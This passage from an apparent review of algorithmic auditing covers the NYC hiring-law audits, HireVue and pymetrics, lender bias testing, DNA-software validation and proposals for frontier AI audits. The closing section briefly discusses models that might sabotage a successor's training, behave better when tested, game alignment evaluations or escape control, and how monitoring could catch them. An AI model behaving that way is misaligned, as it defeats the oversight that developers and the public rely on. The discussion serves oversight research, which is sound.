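The earliest large study is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022). It lists 438 people and 189 organizations involved in algorithm audits or related work, and draws on a survey sent to all 189 organizations and interviews with ten leading practitioners. Of the 152 people who answered the survey, only 56 had worked on an audit, and most of the detailed questions about audit work received between 43 and 46 answers. Most respondents were in the US.

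That survey came before New York's hiring law took effect. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) quotes more from the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) draws on 107 impact assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviews with eight employees. The most substantial recent study, *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. US law has prohibited lending discrimination for nearly 50 years, so lenders' testing programs are much older than most AI auditing.

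All of these people chose to take part. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published New York audits declined. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people. A company with something to hide has little reason to let its staff talk, and auditors may have signed confidentiality agreements. Solarova and colleagues thought it might be infeasible to interview the EU platforms' auditors for this reason. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) adds that motivated staff are more likely to volunteer for studies of responsible AI tools. So the accounts below probably come from the more cooperative organizations.

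Auditors also earn money from audits. In the 2022 survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits. Most respondents weren't auditors, but many were advocates or researchers in the field, so this figure is weak evidence about whether audits work.

### What auditors lacked in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors which of their needs went unmet. The table gives the answers of 43 auditors.

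| What the auditor needed but didn't have | Share |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the client to fix problems by a set date | 65% |
| Power to require changes before launch | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Permission to publish | 37% |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% |
| Contact with people who use the system or are subject to it | 35% |
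| Contact with the staff who build or run it | 23% |

More auditors lacked influence over the system than lacked access to it. But the overall figures include internal auditors, none of whom reported trouble getting data or technical access, while 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of uncommissioned auditors did. These percentages are rough because the survey reached only 16 commissioned and 11 uncommissioned auditors.

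### Clients who avoid or narrow the audit

Auditors ranked clients' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed lawyers. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said company lawyers block internal audits to maintain "plausible deniability around harm".

In New York, clients could also argue that the law didn't cover their tool. One interviewee told the Ada Lovelace Institute that an employer can say "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". An auditor recalled prospective clients who decided they were exempt for this reason. The auditor thought they should have an audit anyway, because a tool used early in hiring still affects who reaches the later stages. That argument is sound, although the auditor had a financial interest in making it.

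Clients that agree to an audit often pay to examine only what the law requires. Most auditors in the 2022 survey (74%) said they looked beyond legally protected groups, but age, race and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of them considered. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the hiring-software company pymetrics, said that clients have no legal duty to check for effects on very small groups, and that the samples are a real problem. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other categories too. The engineer said lenders weren't very interested in working out how to test for the others, because regulators seemed satisfied.

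People affected by a system seldom help decide what an audit covers. In the survey, 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference. An impact assessment in San José, California, suggests what affected people can contribute. The city was piloting software to detect encampments and vehicles that people live in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a process that let community organizations respond to the pilot and inform its scope. Many residents raised concerns about the detection systems themselves, which a test of accuracy alone would not have covered.

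### Getting data from the vendor

New York's law requires employers to get an audit, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary in the process, and that the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept the data from them. Auditors often got controlled access to limited records through a database or interface.

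According to one auditor, some clients were also "frugal" with data at first and gave full access only after the initial results indicated a problem. If those results had shown no problem, the auditor might never have seen the rest.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that nearly three-quarters were internal and that only a quarter discussed any involvement by a vendor. It suggests that insiders do so many of the audits because they have access to the systems. But when an employer has bought its software, its own staff can't see inside the product either.

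*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on 20 hours of interviews with vendors and government agencies about fact sheets, forms on which vendors describe their AI products to public-sector buyers. Participants talked about the risks of disclosure and about using the forms to appear credible, so a buyer who relies on a fact sheet instead of an audit is relying partly on a sales document.

### Missing data on race and sex

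The interviews suggest that some New York audits, besides leaving out applicants of unknown race or sex, contain invented data. One auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and, because the US population is about half male and half female, "just assumed 50/50 across the board" for its selection rates. If the client assumed that women made up half of the applicants and half of those selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 even if the tool had rejected every woman.

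Other auditors said that people in the field guess race and sex from names, which the city prohibits. Some clients told their auditor that they didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity and "therefore we can't be biased", but a tool can disadvantage women even if no one has recorded their sex.

US lenders are more open about estimating customers' race. Many combine surname and location, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had described in a white paper. The estimates can be wrong for individuals, but they let lenders run tests they would otherwise skip.

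Lenders then often keep this information away from the people who build the models. They fear that a developer who uses race in any way, even to reduce a gap, would break the law against treating people differently by race. One engineer said that developers whose model had failed a discrimination test weren't allowed to see the results. They "would just be told to change the model" and had to guess how. Another lender gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how many times they can use it, because a developer who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden demographic information.

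### No agreed way to do an audit

Only 7% of auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardized framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal audit at a social media company. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which also drew on interviews with audit practitioners, found many tools for evaluating AI systems, but these often didn't do enough to help auditors hold anyone accountable.

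The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the audit, some advised on fixing the problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. A few refused to call themselves auditors because they thought anyone who gives advice is no longer independent. Another said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. Both sides have a point, but a firm that helps organize a client's data and then audits the results is partly checking its own work. Some employers had another of their departments do the audit and described the audit as independent.

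The city also gave little guidance on which data to use. One auditor said that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do so. The warning is more credible than the assurance, because it reflects badly on the auditor's own profession.

A law can settle some of these questions by defining the metrics. One interviewee praised New York's law as one of the few policies that define a metric at all, though the city caused delays when it switched from the average to the median partway through. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define an audit too narrowly. Respondents to the 2022 survey split almost evenly on whether regulation should define audits or only provide standards.

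Even after decades of regulation, US lenders have no standard test for disparities between groups. Some calculate impact ratios. One instead compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates. It considers the model low-risk if the predictions don't widen the gap between groups, so a model that exactly reproduced an old disparity would pass.

### Too little staff time

Staff at the streaming company could spot likely harms without much difficulty. For example, one of its systems made compilations of an artist's songs but left out artists with too few tracks. Users in newer markets might get less relevant recommendations because the company had less data on them.

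It was harder to find out how serious these problems were. According to Ashar and colleagues, teams often lacked the time and engineers to run the tests that the company's own guidance recommended, and this work competed with product deadlines. Some teams had inherited old systems after a reorganization and no longer understood them well. Others depended on data from another team's system and couldn't get that team to prioritize the problem. Many also didn't know how large a gap had to be before they should act.

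The assessments still led to some changes, including less use of personal data and improvements to search and recommendations. Ashar and colleagues helped run the process they were studying, and they list these benefits without measuring them. Their account of the obstacles is more persuasive because it doesn't make the company look good.

Outside evaluators are also short of time. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluations. Several said that companies' haste to release a system can conflict with the time a thorough evaluation needs, and they wanted guidance on timeframes before the work begins.

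### Who may publish

When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results, seven supplied some kind of documentation and only four supplied results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Most auditors still agreed in principle that at least some documentation should be public. Across the whole survey, 42% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of full results and methods, while 39% wanted it to require only the key metrics.

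In New York, employers decided whether to publish audits. Some auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that clients had kept completed audits private. Someone who had worked at a vendor said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", the four-fifths threshold, because it could prompt a lawsuit.

These accounts help explain why so few audits are online. They confirm that some finished audits are unpublished, which nobody could learn from searching employers' websites. But they don't show how many there are or what the results were, and outsiders can't check the accounts because the auditors can't hand over the reports.

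Published reports rarely describe the terms of the work. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems and found that only three gave any details on how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Most of those details were about people hired as a comparison group for the AI rather than the evaluators. One interviewee thought that some authors either lacked the time to include such information or believed that the technical details were enough to prove quality.

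### After a bad finding

One New York auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial ("we must have given you the wrong data"), then despair and eventually acceptance. The law requires clients only to publish the result, not to act on it.

In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes that the client didn't make. This includes auditors who had this happen only once, so it doesn't show how often clients ignore recommendations. Some of the recommendations may also have been poor. Internal auditors can struggle to be heard too. One said that the risk and compliance department is the safest place for an audit team but also the worst, because "everybody hates working with" it.

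Lenders have a more developed procedure. If a model produces a large gap between groups, many look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain, though a few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform nearly as well.

The business side then decides whether to use the alternative. One engineer said that company policy lets an executive reject it as not worth the cost and accept the legal risk. The arguments are often about tiny differences. Some developers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who don't, because the original scored 0.50. An outside specialist pointed out that some of the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% with age before they retrain it.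 It's hard to see why they would accept a loss of that size for convenience but not to reduce discrimination.

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated team for this work, and they credited regulators more than lawsuits for its existence. US financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that avoiding an unpleasant examination was a stronger motive than avoiding a court case. New York's hiring law had no routine inspections, and some auditors said clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce it.

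Lenders may now face less pressure. After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the CFPB removed liability for unintentional disparities from its main rule on credit discrimination, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits them.

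## Audits that companies bought and publicised

Companies keep some finished audits private, so the ones they publicise may be unusually flattering. In two of the best-documented cases, the hiring-software sellers HireVue and pymetrics each paid for an audit in 2020 and publicised it in early 2021. Researchers and journalists tend to write about an audit when the company overstated the results or was unusually open, so well-documented cases can show how an audit misleads people, but not how often.

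The table compares the audits of HireVue and pymetrics. It draws on ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) for HireVue and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) for pymetrics.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a commercial firm | Researchers at Northeastern University |
| Fee | Not in the report | $104,465 |
| Question | How could one kind of assessment treat people unfairly? | Does the code apply the four-fifths rule before a model goes into use? |
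| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, documents and data from one client project |
| Main finding | The assessments "work as advertised" on fairness | pymetrics "passed", with qualifications |
| Left out | Assessments customised for a client | Models already in use |
| Not published | Test results by group | Source code, data and one section of the report |

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In November 2019, the privacy group EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleging that HireVue judged applicants with a secret algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition (*In re HireVue*). A month later, HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor.

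HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, to audit its hiring software in April and May 2020. The audit covered one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scores each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and drive, and ranks them. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviews the rest.

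ORCAA describes the audit as an extended conversation. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns together, and ORCAA recorded what the company planned to do about each. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue said it hadn't limited the auditors' access.

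This approach revealed a problem that a table of impact ratios would not have shown. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little usable speech, and the rate differed by ethnicity. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue then had the algorithm score these answers too, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. But ORCAA gives no figures for how this affected those candidates' scores, so readers can't tell whether it helped them.

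The report is weaker on how different groups actually scored, which is what most readers would want to know. ORCAA explains HireVue's own test for adverse impact, which uses the ratio of a group's pass rate to the top group's, but the only ratio it prints is a made-up example. Under HireVue's test, there is no evidence of a substantial gap if the ratio is above 0.8 in a sample of at least 400 people, with at least 50 in each group. Groups of 50 are small for this purpose. If the true pass rates were 35% for a group of 50 and 50% for the top group (a ratio of 0.70), the measured ratio would still be above 0.8 about a fifth of the time.

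### HireVue's press release

In a press release on January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its report, ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, which made the finding seem to cover all its assessments.

The release did mention that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. She may be right, but this is the company's judgment, which ORCAA had declined to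 make.

The release also left out that ORCAA had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were finished. Several publications accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she couldn't comment.

The report's public availability was also disputed. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. HireVue said it had made the report publicly available, and Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, told readers they could download it from the company. Both accounts could be accurate if people had to accept confidentiality terms before downloading it.

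News coverage also made it easy to credit the audit with a change that had started earlier. The headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) mentions both, but HireVue described dropping facial analysis as a separate decision, and ORCAA's report lists it as having begun before the audit.

In April 2021, HireVue (2021) publicised another audit, by Landers Workforce Science, which "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". That wording does not rule out lesser weaknesses. The document that HireVue (2020) released is labelled an executive summary. In January 2023, HireVue began having its tools audited under New York's hiring law.

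### The pymetrics contract

The games in pymetrics's software are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A client's best employees play them, and pymetrics builds a model that recommends applicants who play similarly. The company promised that every model met the four-fifths rule before use, and it paid the Northeastern researchers to check this.

The researchers put Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics online, so outsiders can see terms that usually stay private. The last of three payments was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report within 60. Wilson and colleagues state that the university received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics couldn't make payment depend on a good result. This protects a single audit well from the client's influence, but it does less when a commercial auditor hopes the client will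 come back next year.

The company could read any publication 30 days before the researchers submitted it and ask them to remove trade secrets, but it couldn't edit the text. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the publication describe its efforts. It could share the final report only in full and unedited. A company bound by that rule can still write a misleading press release, but anyone it gives the report to will also get the caveats. Some auditors want stricter terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, told The Markup she had turned down clients who demanded to review an audit before its release.

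Two other terms are less reassuring. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, had to agree not to work for pymetrics's competitors, which is understandable but might deter some experts. The university also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's completion date, so the researchers couldn't rerun their tests if someone questioned the results.

### What the pymetrics auditors tested

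The auditors had far more access than ORCAA had used. They received internal manuals, source code and eight of the working files in which pymetrics's data scientists build models, one a blank template and seven from finished client projects. The company drew five of those seven at random, and the auditors had to trust that it did so honestly. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied but didn't tell the company which tests they would run.

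The auditors confirmed that pymetrics's code applied the four-fifths rule by sex and by race, and that the models didn't use either as an input. They also posed as a dishonest client and fed in false data about employees, but couldn't get a biased model past the checks. The software didn't stop pymetrics's own data scientists from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable.

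The auditors tested whether pymetrics' handling of missing data distorted the fairness check. When a player's results are incomplete, pymetrics fills each gap with the median for all players, and the auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others. They filled the gaps in other ways and ran the check again, and the model they tested still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

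The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also didn't test whether the games predict job performance. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) cites the audit as an example of one limited to concerns the developer chose in advance. That criticism is fair, though Wilson and colleagues list these exclusions prominently.

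Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. Readers concerned about their involvement can read the final report, which the audit team wrote alone. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* provides the report with one section redacted.

### What happened to real applicants

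Wilson and colleagues examined how pymetrics tested its models before use. The company later gave a different team its records of what the models did with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used these records to analyse about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company had no right to edit or veto the team's research.

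Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results like these and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. But US guidelines on hiring discrimination apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

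These percentages cover only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race. The researchers flagged a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. The correction should keep false alarms to about one in 20 flagged positions, so chance can't explain most of them.

About 26% of Black applicants' applications, nearly 40,000, went to the flagged positions. If the software had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants it did not recommend.

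The 2021 audit and the 2026 study can both be right. Before using a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically over 10,000 earlier players with equal shares from each demographic group. But applicants for a particular job may play the games differently. A model might recommend 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.90, but 50% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants for one job, a ratio of 0.72.

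Wilson and colleagues wrote that they couldn't directly check whether the bias group resembled real applicants, but took some comfort from pymetrics's claim that it retested models in use and replaced any that failed. That retesting was outside the scope of their audit, so they were relying on a safeguard that nobody independent had checked.

The 2026 results don't prove that the safeguard failed. The company may have replaced some of the models after finding the same gaps, and some of the records predate the audit. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, though Bommasani and colleagues expect this made them undercount the problem. They also couldn't tell whether the models selected good employees.

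The study also found a harm that neither the four-fifths rule nor the 2021 audit covered, and that auditors can't detect by examining one model at a time. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% weren't recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This is probably because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models keep producing the same result. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

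Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), an audit for the city's hiring law, had given the software a favourable opinion. It found that the company had prepared its bias testing and results in line with the audit criteria "in all material respects". Readers cannot tell from such an opinion how large the gaps between groups were. BABL AI also stated that "the payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered", but readers cannot check this without a payment schedule like Northeastern's.

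The public knows about the gaps only because pymetrics volunteered its records. When disclosure is voluntary, a vendor that shares nothing will often look better than one that shares a lot. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing records, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

### Whether a weak audit is better than none

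In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Trehu argue that an inadequate audit is at best meaningless. At worst, it excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce, because the company gets credit for work it hasn't done and attention moves elsewhere. They argue that this can happen as long as there is no agreement on who may do an audit, what it must cover, what it is for and which methods it should use.

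When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy program. The assessor compares the program with the company's own goals, not with an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although it had lost several court rulings in the same period, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

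Their main case study, Facebook's civil rights audit, fits the argument less well. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The final report, published in July 2020, was too harsh to give much false assurance. It said that some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts were "significant setbacks for civil rights". The problem was that Facebook then made no concrete commitments, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

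That audit also covered only the United States. Facebook commissioned a separate human rights assessment for India, and human rights groups accused the company's executives of delaying the report and narrowing its scope. If the groups were right, Facebook weakened the assessment before anyone outside could read it, which is harder to detect than a misleading press release.

Brookings is more forgiving of weak audits. It criticises HireVue's audit as highly limited but argues that the audit still produced slightly more transparency than a private review would have, and may have led to improvements. It contrasts this with Amazon, which found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. The public learned of it a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

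The Brookings argument is convincing for ORCAA's report, which states its limits on the first two pages. A careful reader can learn about the short answers and see that HireVue hadn't yet studied regional accents. The argument doesn't apply to people who saw only the press release. So a narrow audit is probably better than none if the company describes it accurately and it doesn't replace a better one. The second condition is hard to check, because nobody knows whether HireVue's clients would otherwise have demanded more evidence.

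Brookings also points out that the more thorough of the two hiring audits came from academics with other income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depends on its clients for income. This fits the worry about auditors' pay, but the audits differ in too many other ways to show that pay was the cause. HireVue told The Markup that the request to focus on a single use came from ORCAA.

A company has much less control over an audit it didn't commission. The Gender Shades study found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition and named IBM and Microsoft, among others, to start a public debate. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those companies' products and measured improvements. They also found bias in Amazon's Rekognition, without Amazon's involvement. The named companies might have improved their products anyway, but they couldn't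 narrow the audit's scope or write the announcement of its results. Raji told The Markup that such audits depend heavily on public outcry. Outcry is easier to create over misclassified faces than over a biased interest rate.

### An audit standard for DNA software

Brookings and the German Marshall Fund want clear standards for audits. Brookings suggests that under a good standard, HireVue's exercise might have counted as a case study rather than an audit. But a standard can also lend credibility to weak work, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found with a standard for forensic DNA software.

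Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and software then calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. A high ratio can help convict someone. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US labs use it and that it has been used in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

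A lab has to test such software before using it in casework. This is mostly an internal audit rather than a commissioned one, although Jin and colleagues found signs that STRmix's developers had done some of the testing. In Colorado, for example, the lab's quality director wrote that the developer had submitted the summary and data files.

ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out how to do the testing, mainly so that a lab knows which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the lab had tested. One court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

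Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a voluntary public collection, from labs in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The reports ran to more than 280 pages. The researchers listed every action that followed "shall" in the standard, interpreted each as leniently as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. Under this reading, all five reports could pass. They then compared the reports with the goals described in the standard and its accompanying factsheet.

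| Goal of the standard | What a lab must do | What labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its users | "Include evaluating" the users' inputs | Two labs tested accuracy using the true number of contributors, which analysts wouldn't know |
| Test samples like those in real cases | Cover the range it intends to analyse, without having to state that range | No lab stated its range |
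| Judge the results against criteria set in advance | "Address" accuracy and similar measures | Labs wrote that ratios for true contributors should be "high" |
| Set limits on use | Nothing explicit | No lab ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it found |
| Let outsiders check the work | Document the audit and keep the records | Reports left out details of the samples |

The first gap is probably the most serious. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of these the software's result wrongly suggested that someone whose DNA was in the sample had not contributed. A lab that enters the true number of contributors will never see this error. The standard allows labs to use only the true number because it treats the software's accuracy and the effect of users' inputs as separate items, so a lab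 can cover both without measuring how a wrong estimate affects accuracy.

The New York lab also wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain odd results. That may be true, but the lab didn't test it.

Without criteria set in advance, almost any result can count as a success. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, yet the lab concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A defence lawyer might find a 1.3% false positive rate unacceptable, because each false positive could wrongly implicate someone. New York's earlier report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

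The standard requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. Maryland used a single four-person sample to check whether the software gives consistent answers. Its main accuracy tests used 17 five-person mixtures, compared with New York's 40. Even if the software had made no errors on 17 independent samples, the true error rate could still be about 16%, by the calculation used for a clean audit result. Each mixture allows several comparisons, but those comparisons aren't independent.

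Three of the five reports are older than the standard, and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it. All four could still pass, which suggests that labs may not have had to change much to comply. Jin and colleagues ask whether the standard was meant to improve practice or to make existing practice look legitimate. Their evidence doesn't show which, because a committee that wanted better testing might also choose vague wording to get labs to agree.

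The study has other limits. The researchers deliberately chose the most lenient reading, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. They found five of the roughly 100 such audits they estimate exist, and all five concern STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them detailed knowledge but also a stake in the debate. A lab may also have set limits in internal instructions that its audit report doesn't mention.

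Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify the intermediate steps, requiring a lab to state which samples it plans to analyse, define acceptable performance before testing, and record who did each test. They also want people who challenge the evidence, such as defence lawyers, to help write the standard. A lab could still choose its own error limit, even a lenient one, but it would have to write the limit down, and a defence lawyer could then question it in court.

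## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

An outsider who reviews Anthropic or OpenAI has to assess a stream of general-purpose models, including unreleased ones that the company's staff already use, whereas a forensic lab tests one program that does one job. The most capable general-purpose models are called *frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

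### Why testing the released model isn't enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could do damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

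Apollo Research has a stake in this argument, because it was already trying to become an evaluator inside the companies. But the point about timing is hard to fault. Testing the version that customers got in June can't show what a model did inside the company in March. The invented county's auditor didn't have this problem, because the fraud model affected nobody until the county connected it to real applications.

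Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about a developer can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and people start using it differently. They also warn against *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one component carefully and mistakes the result for a conclusion about the whole company. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in testing while the company stores its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on a poorly protected server.

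METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried reviewing companies as well as models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before they answer. METR first wrote private reports, and the companies approved what it disclosed. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Few of the audits in hiring or on online platforms came with such a statement, though making one reveals nothing confidential.

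The hardest problem may be that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" such risks is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. A model that does well on an alignment test may also have learned in training to game the test. Cotra's objection applies most strongly to overall claims about risk. An outsider can still check narrower facts, such as whether the monitoring software reads the logs of every internal agent.

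### A proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed scheme for such audits in January 2026. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could also define the metrics themselves, whereas auditors of online platforms often left this to their clients.

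Because audits differ so much in depth, the scheme has four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which show how far an auditor relied on the company's word. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks more at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

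A label of this kind would have helped readers of HireVue's press release, who did not know that the auditor had taken the company's word on which fixes were finished. It could also mislead, because the level describes the strength of the evidence, not the result. A company with a damning AAL-2 audit could still advertise that it had reached AAL-2.

To deal with updates, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if an assumption fails. Suppose an auditor concludes on March 1 that a company monitors all its internal AI agents, assuming that every agent runs on one platform. If a research team starts running agents on a second platform on March 20, the finding lapses then, even though the auditor made no mistake. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of fast-changing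 ones and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules than those for most audits described so far. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the company. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before taking up certain work. But Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to the client paying the auditor urgently need exploration, which seems weak given that the Gujarat trial partly tested a solution. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, much like the oversight board that Raji and colleagues want.

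The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Both would follow a standard structure that includes the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The auditor could show the most sensitive material to only part of its team, on the company's premises, or have an AI system summarize what the company won't share directly. Using an AI summary would require care because the auditor would have to trust it.

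The paper has dozens of authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would gain from more of it. The scheme borrows sensibly from more mature industries, but nobody has tested whether audits at a higher level find more problems.

### The Hugging Face investigation

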